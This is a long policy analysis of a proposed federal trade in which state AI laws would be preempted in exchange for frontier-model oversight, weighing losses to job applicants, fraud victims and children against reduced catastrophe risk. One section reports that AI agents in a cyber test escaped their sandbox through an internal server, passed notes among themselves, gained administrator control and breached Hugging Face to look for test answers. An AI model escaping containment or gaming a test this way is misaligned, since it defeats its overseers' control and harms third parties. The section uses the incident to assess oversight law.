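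Suppose L is $500 million, an invented figure. If H is $1 billion, the property damage at which an incident counts as catastrophic under the frontier laws, the package must cut the yearly probability of catastrophe by 50 percentage points. That is possible only if the probability is already at least 50%. If H is $1 trillion, the required cut is only 0.05 percentage points, or 1 chance in 2,000. The argument therefore depends on catastrophes far larger than the legal threshold.

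L covers only the harm that the lost laws would have prevented. If biased hiring software cost applicants $5 billion a year and state rules would have stopped a tenth of that, L would be $500 million. L also depends on the bill's wording. The FRONTIER Act would leave most present-harm protections alone, so its L might be close to zero, and almost any cut in risk would justify it. A bill that permanently voided hiring rules would be much harder to defend, because the loss would recur every year and could grow as more employers bought the software. At 20 percent growth a year, an annual loss of $500 million would reach about $3.1 billion after ten years.

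The cut in risk has to be measured from existing law. Suppose the yearly probability of a trillion-dollar catastrophe would be 0.30 percent with no frontier laws, 0.25 percent with the state laws, and 0.22 percent with the federal package. A sponsor could advertise a cut of 0.08 percentage points, which exceeds the 0.05 needed. But the package would lower the risk by only 0.03 points more than the state laws already do, which is less than the cut needed.

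The June draft would have suspended state laws for three years, but its auditors would have worked for only about two. Losses of $500 million a year would total $1.5 billion over the three years. If the benefit came only from the audits, they would have had to cut the risk of a trillion-dollar catastrophe by 0.075 percentage points in each of their two years to offset those losses.

The same figures give the expected cost of waiting for a bill without the concession. If federal oversight would cut the risk of a trillion-dollar catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points a year, each year of delay costs $1 billion in expected harm. Giving up the hiring rule for three years costs $1.5 billion. Waiting would therefore be better if a bill without the concession were sure to pass in a year, but not if it were likely to take two.

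### Whether federal duties would have stopped the Hugging Face breach

The argument fails if the package doesn't make a catastrophe less likely. No one has yet observed the effect of a federal frontier law, but the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face allows a rough test of what the proposed duties might do.

OpenAI described the breach in a technical report in August. The company had been running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit security flaws, and had switched off some safeguards to see what the models could do. The AI agents taking the test had no open connection to the internet, but they could install software through an internal server. They found flaws in the server, reached the internet and looked for the test's answers at Hugging Face. Between July 11 and July 13, they broke into parts of its production systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

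OpenAI had warnings well before that. On May 8 an agent tried to break through the same server to finish a spreadsheet task that it couldn't complete offline. Within days, agents were leaving notes there for one another. Around May 26 an internal team noticed the notes and some forbidden internet access. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and on-call staff traced it to ExploitGym but advised that the test could continue. After the server crashed in early July, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline and fixed what they had found, and OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on July 7. The next day agents got out again through a different flaw.

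OpenAI did not have to report any of this to California. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that a state emergency official told a hearing in August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" under SB 53, which counts loss of control only if it causes death or injury. The FRONTIER Act has no such condition, and would give a developer 72 hours to report a loss of control once it knew enough to reasonably believe one had occurred.

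A great deal depends on when those 72 hours would have started:

| Event that starts the clock | Report due | Time before the July 11 intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Internal team notices the agents' activity, about May 26 | About May 29 | About six weeks |
| Monitoring alarm, June 27 | June 30 | Eleven days |
| Responders find administrator-level control, July 5 | July 8 | Three days |
| OpenAI connects its agents to the breach, July 20 | July 23 | None; two days after OpenAI's own public disclosure |

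The definitions in the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives don't include "loss of control", so a company could argue that agents roaming an internal server were still under its control. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response didn't grasp the significance of the agents' messages in early July, and people are unlikely to report what they haven't recognized. A clear definition with examples would help.

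An early report might not have stopped the breach either. The Secretary of Commerce could have ordered OpenAI to suspend the test only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, and a few agents misusing a software server in June probably wouldn't have qualified. The new federal office would have had to review the report, but it might have taken no further action.

The public would not necessarily have learned more, either. The bill's co-sponsor Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, said in a press release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office that this was the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors", but incident reports under the bill would be confidential. Congress would receive anonymized totals once a year, and state attorneys general could ask for the reports.

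Continuous outside assessment would have had a better chance of catching the problem. OpenAI let the research groups METR and Redwood Research investigate within limits it set. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says they could examine only events from July 7 to July 13, while Mission Local gives the period as June 26 to July 13. Neither period includes the warnings in May. According to Mission Local, the researchers also agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded.

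Under the FRONTIER Act, a company of OpenAI's size would have to give a licensed assessor timely access to unredacted records, systems and staff, including those involved in internal uses of its models. The assessor would have to disclose any material limits on its access. It could lose its license if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had spotted the problem and recommended an adequate fix. An assessor with that access and incentive might well have asked why agents were exchanging messages through a software server.

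Scott Wiener, the California senator who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Mission Local that the earlier bill would have covered the breach. He was running for Congress at the time and had an interest in saying so. SB 1047 would have required yearly audits, which could easily have missed the events at OpenAI because they took only about nine weeks from the first attempt on the server to the intrusion.

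An employee who disagreed with the June decision to let the test continue could have been another safeguard. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, points out that the FRONTIER Act would let members of the public report incidents but dropped the June draft's protections for whistleblowers. Bullock notes that state laws, including California's, already protect people who report violations of the law. He is concerned about dangers that break no law, which the June draft didn't cover either. Letting a risky test continue may well be one of them.

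The breach also bears on how likely a catastrophe is. OpenAI called it the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorization, and Mission Local reports that Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed incidents of their own. But nobody died, and OpenAI says that, by its own measurement, the instructions and software it uses with the public ChatGPT can reduce the tendency to attack infrastructure in the test more than a hundredfold. The breach is good evidence that a leading developer can lose control of its agents and overlook the signs for weeks, but much weaker evidence about how likely such a failure is to kill thousands of people.

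### What the federal duties would add to state law

Some federal duties would add almost nothing to enacted law. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to send Commerce quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Cal OES's web page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* shows that SB 53 already requires the same summaries on the same schedule. A company that wants a different schedule would need Commerce's agreement under the federal bill, while in California it need only inform the state. SB 53 also gives the public a way to report incidents, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025).

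Companies decide how informative their published safety frameworks are, and xAI's is cursory. Bullock says California has no realistic way to make xAI provide the detail that its competitors' frameworks usually contain. New York's new office can write some rules, but he doubts that a state financial regulator could supervise California software companies as closely as the Commerce Department could.

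Disclosure doesn't stop a company from lowering its standards, either. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites a finding by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain danger points. SB 53 lets a developer change its framework if it publishes an explanation. The FRONTIER Act would also allow changes, but Commerce could set minimum requirements that any revision would have to meet. Most of the additional reduction in risk would therefore have to come from federal minimums and continuous assessment.

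A requirement to report every loss of control would also improve on enacted law, but California might soon adopt one itself. Since the breach, OpenAI's leaders have called for a stronger SB 53, and Governor Newsom's office says the law was meant to change as threats do. Section 9 of the July bill would stop California from adding the requirement. A sponsor who counts federal incident reporting as a benefit should subtract what the states would probably have done without the bill.

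### Building federal capacity early

Bullock's main argument for a federal law is that AI could have extremely serious consequences for national security within ten years, and possibly within two. If it does, someone may have to intervene in complicated ways, and he expects that work to fall to the federal government. Building the expertise takes more than a few months, so he thinks Congress should start before it knows exactly what the experts will have to do. This argument doesn't depend on the first year's audits.

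On this view, measuring only the first year's benefit misses most of it. Suppose a law doesn't reduce the yearly risk of a trillion-dollar catastrophe for two years, while the new office hires and trains its staff, and then reduces it by 0.2 percentage points in each of the next three. The expected benefit over five years is $6 billion. Losses of $500 million a year over the same period come to $2.5 billion, so the package would be worthwhile despite having no benefit in the first two years.

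The case for preparing in advance is obvious. In June the administration had to improvise with export controls to get Anthropic's Fable 5 withdrawn, and Bullock fears that without legislation national security agencies will keep handling such cases one at a time, on doubtful legal authority. But Congress can pay for expertise without overriding any state law. The June draft authorized $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which could hire engineers with that money while Illinois enforced its hiring rule. The capacity argument supports the concession only if Congress won't provide the money and powers without it.

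The plan also depends on officials such as Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose commitment Bullock doubts. Under the FRONTIER Act, Lutnick or his successor would appoint the under secretary who writes the rules and licenses the assessors.

Lau and colleagues describe other reasons for doubt. They cite New York Times reporting that Commerce agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer suspected of smuggling chips, until Nvidia's legal team contacted them. The case then went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Lutnick's family influenced his decisions. These allegations are unproven and concern chip exports, but the FRONTIER Act would ask the same department to be strict with companies at least as powerful as Nvidia's customers.

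Bullock replies that even badly used powers could be worth having, because a later official, or a frightened one, could start using them without waiting for Congress. The legislator can include her doubts in the calculation. If she thinks there is a 40 percent chance that Commerce will use its powers seriously, and that the powers will have no effect otherwise, then serious use must cut the risk by 0.125 points for the average cut to reach the required 0.05.

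The FRONTIER Act would rule out another emergency use of export controls like the one in June. If Commerce then refused to issue emergency orders, and preemption stopped states from strengthening their own oversight, the package might leave the country less safe than existing law does.

### Probabilities nobody can measure

Insurers can estimate the chance of a house fire because there have been many fires, but nobody has a comparable record for catastrophes caused by frontier models. KQED points out that no rule requires companies to tell the public when a model escapes its test environment, so outsiders can't even count the near misses. Better reporting would eventually help, but the legislator has to vote before she has that data.

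A legislator who votes against the package because she can't measure the risk is still guessing that its benefit is smaller than L. She can use the formula without an exact estimate, by asking whether a cut of 0.05 points is believable given what the auditors and officials would actually do.

The harder problem arises when most of the expected benefit comes from the least likely disasters. Here is an invented package that reduces the risk of three sizes of catastrophe:

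| Harm of one catastrophe | Cut in yearly probability | Expected harm avoided each year |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1 percentage point | $10 million |
| $1 trillion | 0.01 points | $100 million |
| $100 trillion | 0.001 points | $1 billion |

The total of $1.11 billion is more than twice an L of $500 million. But about 90 percent of it comes from the last row, where the package supposedly prevents one disaster in 100,000 years. If the true figure is one in a million years, the total falls to $210 million, which is less than L, and the package fails. The legislator could not learn from any audit or experiment which figure is right.

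If H is large enough, the same reasoning would justify almost any concession. Someone could demand that Congress repeal every civil rights law in exchange for a safety measure with a one-in-a-billion chance of saving humanity. Most people would refuse, and their refusal wouldn't depend on a lower estimate of that chance.

Supporters of oversight can reply that they don't think the danger is tiny. Someone who estimates a several percent chance of an AI catastrophe over the next decade isn't relying on a one-in-a-billion possibility, and governments prepare for pandemics that are about as likely. This reply defends AI safety in general, but supporters of a particular bill must also show how much it would reduce the danger. Even if the chance of catastrophe is 5 percent, a duty to publish documents might reduce it by very little.

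Huge stakes also magnify the package's possible harms. Bullock worries that the June draft could lock in a 2026 framework for years, while more capable models come to need stronger rules. If this raised the yearly probability of a $100 trillion disaster by 0.001 points, it would cancel the benefit in the last row of the table. Supporters who count a small chance that the audits prevent such a disaster also have to count a small chance that preemption blocks a state law that would have prevented it.

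### Adding up harms to different people

The formula adds everyone's losses together, so enough small ones can outweigh any large one. Some philosophers reject this. In *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, Voorhoeve (2015) imagines a health official who can either save one young adult's life or spare many people a less serious harm. He argues that preventing enough cases of paraplegia can take priority over saving the life, but that preventing mild headaches can't, however many people would have them.

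Voorhoeve's test is whether someone facing the lesser harm could rightly put herself first. A woman about to become paraplegic may use her own medicine to save herself, even if it would otherwise save a stranger's life, but a woman about to have a headache may not. The official may therefore add paraplegias together and weigh them against the death, while headaches don't count at all. In a survey that Voorhoeve reports, 64 percent of 532 respondents agreed with him about both harms, while 31 percent said that no number of paraplegias could outweigh the death either. Most respondents were philosophy students or subscribers to a philosophy mailing list, and he accepts that they weren't representative.

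Voorhoeve's principle would change what belongs in H. A cyberattack that took $10 each from 100 million people would do $1 billion in damage and reach the legal threshold. But nobody may keep $10 if giving it up would save a child's life, so these losses could never outweigh a single suicide that a chatbot law would have prevented. If an attack bankrupted thousands of families, their claims might be strong enough to count.

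The principle can also help supporters of the trade. It would probably be wrong for a person to save her own job application if a stranger would die as a result. If so, the combined losses of a million rejected applicants couldn't outweigh one death that the audits were certain to prevent. Years without work might count against that death, but an ordinary rejection wouldn't. A suicide is as grave as any single death in a catastrophe, so the principle gives a legislator more reason to protect chatbot laws for children than to protect hiring rules.

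Views of this kind remain disputed. Liao and Lim (2024), in *Lives, Limbs, and Liver Spots*, defend a version that relies on a threshold, while Horton (2021), in *Partial aggregation in ethics*, finds that such views run into problems in cases involving very large numbers of people. Voorhoeve's paper deals only with natural harms and choices whose results are certain. Here, though, the package is not certain to save any particular person, and companies' products cause many of the harms on the other side.

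Contractualism, a theory associated with the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, judges a policy by whether anyone could reasonably object to it, comparing objections one at a time without adding them up. For policies that impose risks, Frick's *Contractualism and social risk* (2015) defends comparing people's prospects before anyone knows who will be harmed. On this view, a vaccination program that will kill a few children can be acceptable because it improves every child's prospects.

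The trade doesn't improve everyone's chances. Suppose a catastrophe would kill 1 percent of Americans and the package cuts its yearly probability by 0.05 percentage points. Each person's risk of dying that year then falls by 1 in 200,000. Suppose losing the hiring rule also gives a 58-year-old applicant an extra 5 percent chance of missing out on a job this year. People accept larger risks of death than 1 in 200,000 to earn a living, so she could reasonably say that the package makes her worse off. A retired man gains the same small increase in safety and gives up nothing, but his gain is much smaller than her loss, so her objection to the package is stronger than his claim to it when the two are compared one to one.

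Yet the package would save an average of 1,700 lives a year, and a supporter can fairly say that any method of comparison that leaves them out must be missing something. The applicant's advocate could answer that no actual year would match this average. In 1,999 years out of 2,000, the package would save nobody from this catastrophe, while applicants would lose jobs every year.

Other contractualists compare the harms that people actually suffer. This approach gives more weight to the applicants' losses, since some of them are nearly certain, but it can rule out useful activities that will predictably hurt someone. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, finds problems with both approaches and proposes counting both the harms people suffer and the risks they live with. The legislator would then have to weigh everyone's exposure to catastrophe together with the lost jobs, and could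 not decide on the basis of either alone.

Compensation would help answer the applicant's objection. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that a theory concerned only with prospects can't explain why the victims of a useful but risky practice deserve payment afterward, as most people think they do. If the package avoids billions of dollars in expected harm, Congress could charge frontier developers a fee and use the money to help applicants bring claims under ordinary discrimination law. This would still not satisfy someone who thinks equal treatment is a right that no sum of benefits can override.

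## Who pays for the concession and who gains

The same package would affect the retired man, the 58-year-old job applicant, companies, parents and state officials very differently. The table lists what each group could lose and gain under the broadest kind of trade, a federal bill that voids state laws written for AI and in return requires audits of frontier models. A narrower bill such as the FRONTIER Act would take much less from the first three groups.

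| Group | Could lose | Could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Job applicants and tenants | State rules on biased software, and notice that a company uses it | A share of any added safety |
| Fraud victims | State duties on makers of tools such as voice-cloning software | A share of any added safety |
| Children and parents | Rules on chatbots, and the right to sue under them | A share of any added safety |
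| State attorneys general | Power to enforce the voided laws | Perhaps a role in enforcing federal duties |
| Frontier developers | Money and secrecy, because of the audits | One set of rules, and freedom from state duties |
| Smaller firms | Little | Lower compliance costs |
| The public at risk from a catastrophe | Future state frontier laws | A lower risk, if the audits work |

Everyone shares the added safety, but a few groups bear most of the losses. Estimating those losses requires separating the harm that AI does from the part that a threatened law would have prevented. That part is much harder to measure because most of these laws are very new or have not taken effect.

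### Job applicants and tenants

In 2023 Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells hiring software, claiming that its screening tools discriminated against him and other applicants by race, age and disability. In May 2025 the court let his lawyers notify other older applicants. More than 15,000 people who suspect the software have since joined the age claim, though that number doesn't measure how many applicants the software rejected.

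Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes two filings from November 10 in which Workday asked the judge, Rita Lin, not to let applicants sue as a group. Workday said that for the great majority of the 15,000 applicants, there is no evidence that its AI features scored or ranked them, and that employers decide whom to reject. It also said that applicants described the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

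That last point proves little, because almost everyone who joins such a lawsuit has rejections to report. To detect bias, someone would have to compare how often older and younger applicants got through at each kind of employer. According to Workday, the records the plaintiffs obtained contain no ages, so their expert did not analyze age. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

Few other applicants have sued over such tools. Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent*, a French version of a Reuters story, cites experts who think this may be because many applicants don't know that employers use AI software. The small number of lawsuits is therefore weak evidence that bias is rare.

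Researchers can also test models directly by submitting the same résumé under different names. Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan of the University of Washington tested three language models this way in 2024. The models preferred names typical of white people in 85 percent of tests and names typical of women in 11 percent. Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks found bias in the other direction in 2025. When they added realistic details about the employer, the models they tested favored Black and female candidates, and interview rates differed by up to 12 percent. The direction of the bias seems to depend on the model and the instructions. Neither study followed real applicants through the hiring process, so we can't tell from them how many people lose jobs this way.

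Tenants face similar software. Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, sued the company SafeRent after a landlord rejected her because of her SafeRent score. The company settled the case in 2024 for about $2.3 million. She and the other plaintiffs relied on the federal Fair Housing Act and on state laws that don't single out AI. They could have brought the same claims under a federal bill that voided only AI-specific laws.

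### What Colorado took back

An AI-specific law can require companies to look for bias before anyone sues. Colorado passed such a law and then repealed it.

Suppose an employer in Denver uses software to screen accountants and rejects a woman of 58. Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which will never take effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026), would have required both the employer and the software's developer to use reasonable care to protect her from algorithmic discrimination. The employer would also have had to run a risk management program and assess the system's impact. After rejecting her, it would have had to give her the main reasons, let her correct wrong data and, where technically feasible, let her appeal to a human reviewer.

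SB 189, which replaces the Colorado AI Act, starts on January 1, 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). An employer that uses AI hiring software will have to tell applicants so. If the software materially influenced a rejection, the employer must describe the decision and the software's role in plain language (Brightmine, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*) within 30 days (Dupree, *Colorado Replaces Landmark AI Act*).

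The applicant can still correct wrong data, but can ask a person to reconsider the decision only where such a review is commercially reasonable. When a review does take place, the reviewer must have authority to overturn the decision, consider the primary evidence and not simply defer to the software (Holland & Knight, 2026).

A rejected job applicant in Colorado keeps much of what the old AI act offered her. But the legislature eliminated the duty to prevent discrimination in the first place, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). A human reviewer may notice that the software misread her last job, but is unlikely to notice that it marks down everyone who graduated before 1990, because that requires comparing hundreds of applications. The old act's impact assessments might have included that comparison.

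Neither law lets private individuals sue, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Colorado Legislature Repeals and Replaces Colorado AI Act* (2026), so she depends on the attorney general. Under the rules described in Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*, the attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a correctable violation before taking action, unless the violation was knowing or repeated.

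Colorado reduced businesses' duties without getting frontier oversight in return. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* traces the new law to several years of negotiation between people who wanted consumer protection and companies worried about costs. The state may also have hoped to escape the lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department. Job applicants have the same protection against catastrophe as before. A member of Congress who proposes to void hiring rules in exchange for federal audits is at least offering applicants the audits in return.

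### What federal civil rights law still covers

Federal law bars employers from discriminating by race, sex, age or disability. Intent to discriminate is hard for applicants to prove when software did the sorting. They therefore rely on disparate impact claims, which cover practices that disadvantage a protected group without good reason, whatever the employer intended.

The federal government has largely stopped bringing such claims. In April 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces employment discrimination law, to stop using disparate impact. The EEOC's guidance on bias in hiring software has also disappeared, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. The order doesn't bind private plaintiffs, and Mobley's lawyers still use the theory, as a lawyer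 notes in Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*.

Older applicants' remaining protection depends on where they sue. In March 2026 Lin ruled that the federal age discrimination law covers job applicants, according to HR Dive. In July she refused to let Workday appeal the disparate impact question immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, so the appeals court above her may not consider it for some time. But the federal appeals court that covers Illinois held in *Kleber v. CareFusion* in 2019 that applicants cannot bring disparate impact claims under the age law.

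A 58-year-old applicant who sues a Chicago employer in federal court under that law would therefore have to prove intent. The Illinois hiring rule applies to the effects of software, whether or not the employer intended them. If Congress voided that rule, she could still use the state's general ban on age discrimination, but federal law would be a poor substitute for the rule.

General state law can fill some of the gaps. In June Judge Lin allowed claims against Workday under California's employment discrimination law to proceed. HR Dive reports that the company had not disputed that it designed and ran its tools in California, or that the rejections originated there. On that reasoning, California's law might also help applicants who live elsewhere. The law isn't specific to AI, so most of the federal proposals would leave it in force.

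### Fraud victims

The FBI counted AI-related fraud separately for the first time in its report on 2025. It received 22,364 such complaints, with losses of $893 million, according to SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026). Those losses were about 4 percent of the $20.9 billion in total reported losses from online crime. The average AI-related loss was about $40,000, nearly twice the average for all complaints, probably because $632 million of the AI-related losses came from investment scams, which tend to take large sums. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* also reports the $632 million figure.

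The FBI told The Register that it identifies these cases from what victims write and the keywords they use, according to Shadow AI Watch. A pensioner who never realizes she heard a cloned voice won't mention AI, and other victims may blame AI wrongly. The FBI said only that the number could be higher.

The Federal Trade Commission's larger figure covers fraud of every kind, with a record of about $16 billion in reported losses in 2025. AARP, an organization for older Americans, points out that the FTC's data overlap with the FBI's, so the two totals shouldn't be added together. Both leave out victims who never report. An FTC official quoted in The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says* called reported losses a fraction of actual ones.

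The Consumer Federation of America tried to correct for this. It estimated true losses from online crime at $148.2 billion and from AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). Both figures are about seven times what the FBI reported. The federation therefore seems to have assumed that victims report AI fraud about as often as other online crime, and any mistakes in how the FBI identifies AI also affect its AI estimate.

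The trade would affect only a small part of these losses. Fraud is a crime with or without AI, and the main federal proposals would not change ordinary fraud law. The laws at risk are mostly those that put duties on toolmakers, such as a requirement that voice-cloning companies check who uses their software. If such rules stopped 5 percent of AI-related fraud, they would save about $45 million a year by the FBI's figure, or $315 million by the Consumer Federation's. The 5 percent is invented, and many scammers would switch to foreign tools.

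### Children and parents

Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI in 2024 after the suicide of her 14-year-old son. Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in 2025 after he died at 16. Both families relied on ordinary law about negligence, defective products and wrongful death, because California had not yet passed SB 243. Garcia's case ended in a settlement. Such suits show that the harm is grave, but not how common it is or how often it would not have happened without a chatbot.

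Families may also lack the evidence they need. Bot Mutiny describes a later suit against Google over a 13-year-old girl's use of its Gemini chatbot. The suit relies on her school's logs of her searches, which contain Gemini's replies only where she pasted or repeated them. Its claim under California's chatbot law may depend on an exclusion in that law.

The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which receives reports from technology companies, counted about 67,000 reports of child abuse imagery involving generative AI in 2024 and more than 1 million in 2025. The great majority of the 2025 reports came from Amazon, which had found abuse material in data it collected to train models. The increase mostly reflects one company's scanning, so it is weak evidence of how many new images people made with AI.

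A threatened law would prevent only some of this harm. SB 243's protocol for suicidal users could plausibly save lives, while its reminders to take a break seem less likely to. The US Department of Transportation values each life saved at more than $13 million when it judges safety rules. By that measure, chatbot laws that prevented ten suicides a year would be worth more than $130 million a year. There is no reported total for biased hiring from which to start such an estimate, so a legislator who counts unmeasured losses as zero will undercount the losses of job applicants harmed by bias the most.

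### Why bills exempt children more often

The 2025 Senate compromise and the December 2025 executive order both made exceptions for child safety laws but not for laws against bias. In the June 2026 talks, child safety measures were offered in return for preemption. The FRONTIER Act treats the two more evenly, because its savings clauses cover both minors and civil rights.

Concern about child safety can decide votes, and it helped turn Blackburn against her own compromise. Parents of a dead child can testify to Congress about a particular chatbot, but applicants rejected by software usually can't testify about it because they don't know it was used.

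The parties also disagree about what bias is. Many Republicans don't think an unintended difference between groups is discrimination, and Trump's order on disparate impact reflects that view. By contrast, nearly everyone in Congress thinks a chatbot shouldn't encourage a child to kill himself. A hiring rule also has more potential opponents, because it binds every employer that uses the software, whereas relatively few companies run chatbots popular with children.

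A more principled reason for the difference is that civil rights law has covered hiring for decades, so an applicant who loses an AI-specific rule can still turn to that law. Legislators wrote few general laws with chatbots in mind. But Garcia and the Raines could sue under general law too, and the general law that protects an older applicant in Illinois has a large gap. Alejandra Montoya-Boyer of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights called it "unacceptable" to leave civil rights out of a federal law, according to Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption*. She feared that faulty software would shut people out of jobs, housing and health care.

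### State officials and voters

State attorneys general would lose the most from preemption where they are the only enforcers. If Congress voided Colorado's SB 189, no official or applicant could enforce its notice and review duties. The FRONTIER Act would let attorneys general enforce its federal duties, but the power to sue OpenAI over its safety framework would not help them act against a biased employer in Denver.

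Voters would also lose some influence. Zephyr Teachout, a law professor quoted by Route Fifty, called the June draft's preemption "illegitimate as a democratic matter" because people need to be able to respond to AI in real time. Voters elect Congress too, so a national rule isn't undemocratic merely because it displaces state ones. Her point about time is stronger, because a state legislature can amend a chatbot law within months of a death and Congress rarely acts that fast.

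### The $600 billion estimate

Companies would gain mainly from lower compliance costs and fewer lawsuits. The most ambitious estimate of the wider benefit is in the Computer & Communications Industry Association's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025). Trevor Wagener, the association's chief economist, calculated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion from 2026 through 2035. CFO Dive notes that the association lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google.

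About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue. Wagener started from a forecast that AI would raise US output by 1.5 percent by 2035, calculated the extra output for each year, and assumed the government would collect 17.3 percent of it. For 2035, this gives $659 billion in extra output and $114 billion in extra tax.

The forecast comes from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania. In *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, Arnon (2025) compared an economy that adopts AI with one that has no AI. Wagener used the same 1.5 percent as the difference between an economy with preemption and one without it. That would be correct only if state laws prevented AI from raising output at all. If preemption accounted for a tenth of AI's effect, the extra revenue would be $56 billion. If it accounted for a hundredth, the extra revenue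 would be less than $6 billion. Arnon's forecast provides no basis for choosing between these shares. His very preliminary estimate was that AI as a whole would reduce federal deficits by $400 billion over those ten years, which is less than Wagener attributed to preemption alone.

The other $39 billion would come from cheaper federal contracts. Wagener assumed that AI makes workers who use it 15 percent more productive and that preemption would increase AI use by 20 percent at firms selling professional services. He multiplied the two to get 3 percent and applied that to $1.3 trillion of spending. But the multiplication works only if an additional 20 percent of all workers start using AI. If 40 percent already use it and the number of users grows by 20 percent, the additional users are 8 percent of workers, and the saving falls to about $16 billion. Wagener also assumed that contractors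 would pass on the whole saving, and he gave no evidence that state laws reduce AI use by any particular amount.

Six months earlier, in CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025), Wagener had put the total benefit at up to $269 billion. His estimate then more than doubled. Much of the increase came from compounding annual growth, which he had not done in the May version. State law changed far too little in those six months to explain it. The procurement saving fell from $65 billion to $39 billion because Wagener lowered his productivity assumption.

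Even a sound estimate of this kind would apply only to broad preemption. The FRONTIER Act would leave most state AI laws in force, so its supporters can't claim the savings from removing them. Wagener also didn't subtract the harm those laws would have prevented.

### Compliance costs for smaller firms

An opinion article in the Washington Examiner argues that differing state laws favor the largest companies, which can afford the lawyers. The argument is plausible for a small firm that sells hiring software in twenty states. That is a reason to make the rules on hiring software uniform or to exempt small firms from the paperwork, but it has little to do with frontier models.

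Crenshaw, of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, cites a Common Sense Institute projection that Colorado would lose 40,000 jobs and $7 billion in output under its 2024 act. Because the act never took effect, nobody can test the projection. It also doesn't measure what Colorado gained by switching laws, since the replacement has its own costs.

The European Commission produced much lower figures in 2021, when it proposed the AI Act. It estimated that making a typical high-risk system worth about 170,000 euros comply would cost 6,000 to 7,000 euros, and that checking it would cost another 3,000 to 7,500, for a total of 5 to 9 percent of the system's price. The Commission was promoting its own law and had an interest in a low number, just as the Chamber has in a high one. The Commission also counted the cost for a single system, while the Common Sense Institute tried to project the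 effects on a whole economy.

### Gains that could pay the losers

Suppose, using invented figures, that a broad package costs job applicants $500 million a year, saves companies $300 million in compliance costs and reduces the expected harm from catastrophes by $1 billion. The winners gain $1.3 billion, so they could repay the applicants in full and still be $800 million ahead. The package so passes the Kaldor-Hicks test, named after the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks. A policy passes if the winners *could* compensate the losers and remain better off, even if they never do.

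If someone actually pays the applicants $500 million, no group ends up worse off, and the policy is what economists call a Pareto improvement. Without that payment, an applicant loses a legal claim, even though the country is richer and safer on average.

Paying her is harder than the sum suggests because most of the winners' gain is a lower risk of disaster, which they can't hand over as cash. The companies could contribute at most $300 million without ending up worse off themselves, so taxpayers would have to provide the other $200 million, in effect paying for their own added safety.

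The test also measures gains and losses by what people would pay or accept, which depends on how much money they have. An unemployed applicant might be able to pay only a few hundred dollars to keep the hiring rule, however much she needs it, but might refuse to give it up for less than several thousand. An analyst who uses the first figure will find the concession cheap, partly because the people who lose the protection are poor.

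Wagener suggested, as an illustration, that the $600 billion could pay every adult citizen a $2,500 "AI dividend check". The preemption bills before Congress contained no such payment. Equal checks would also be poorly targeted, since an applicant who lost a year's salary because a company's software rejected her would receive the same amount as an executive at that company.

### What a package could offer them

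A package could compensate the people who lose protections in several ways, some of which would cost very little:

- Congress could amend the federal age discrimination law to let job applicants bring disparate impact claims. This would help the applicants in Illinois who have most to lose. Previous attempts have failed, as Workday pointed out in its defense, according to HR Dive.
- It could require companies that sell hiring or tenant-screening software to keep results by age, race and sex, so that applicants and their experts could test for bias.
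- A fee on the largest frontier developers could pay for lawyers and statisticians to bring discrimination claims.
- Families of children who die or suffer serious harm could get a right to the child's full conversations with a chatbot.
- Banks could have to refund victims of certain scams. Britain already requires this for many people whom criminals trick into making a bank transfer.
- Federal grants could help state attorneys general enforce the general laws on fraud and discrimination that survive.

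Money can't replace every protection. It may restore a pensioner's savings, but it can't undo a suicide, so the package would need a federal child-safety rule at least as strong as the state rule it removes.

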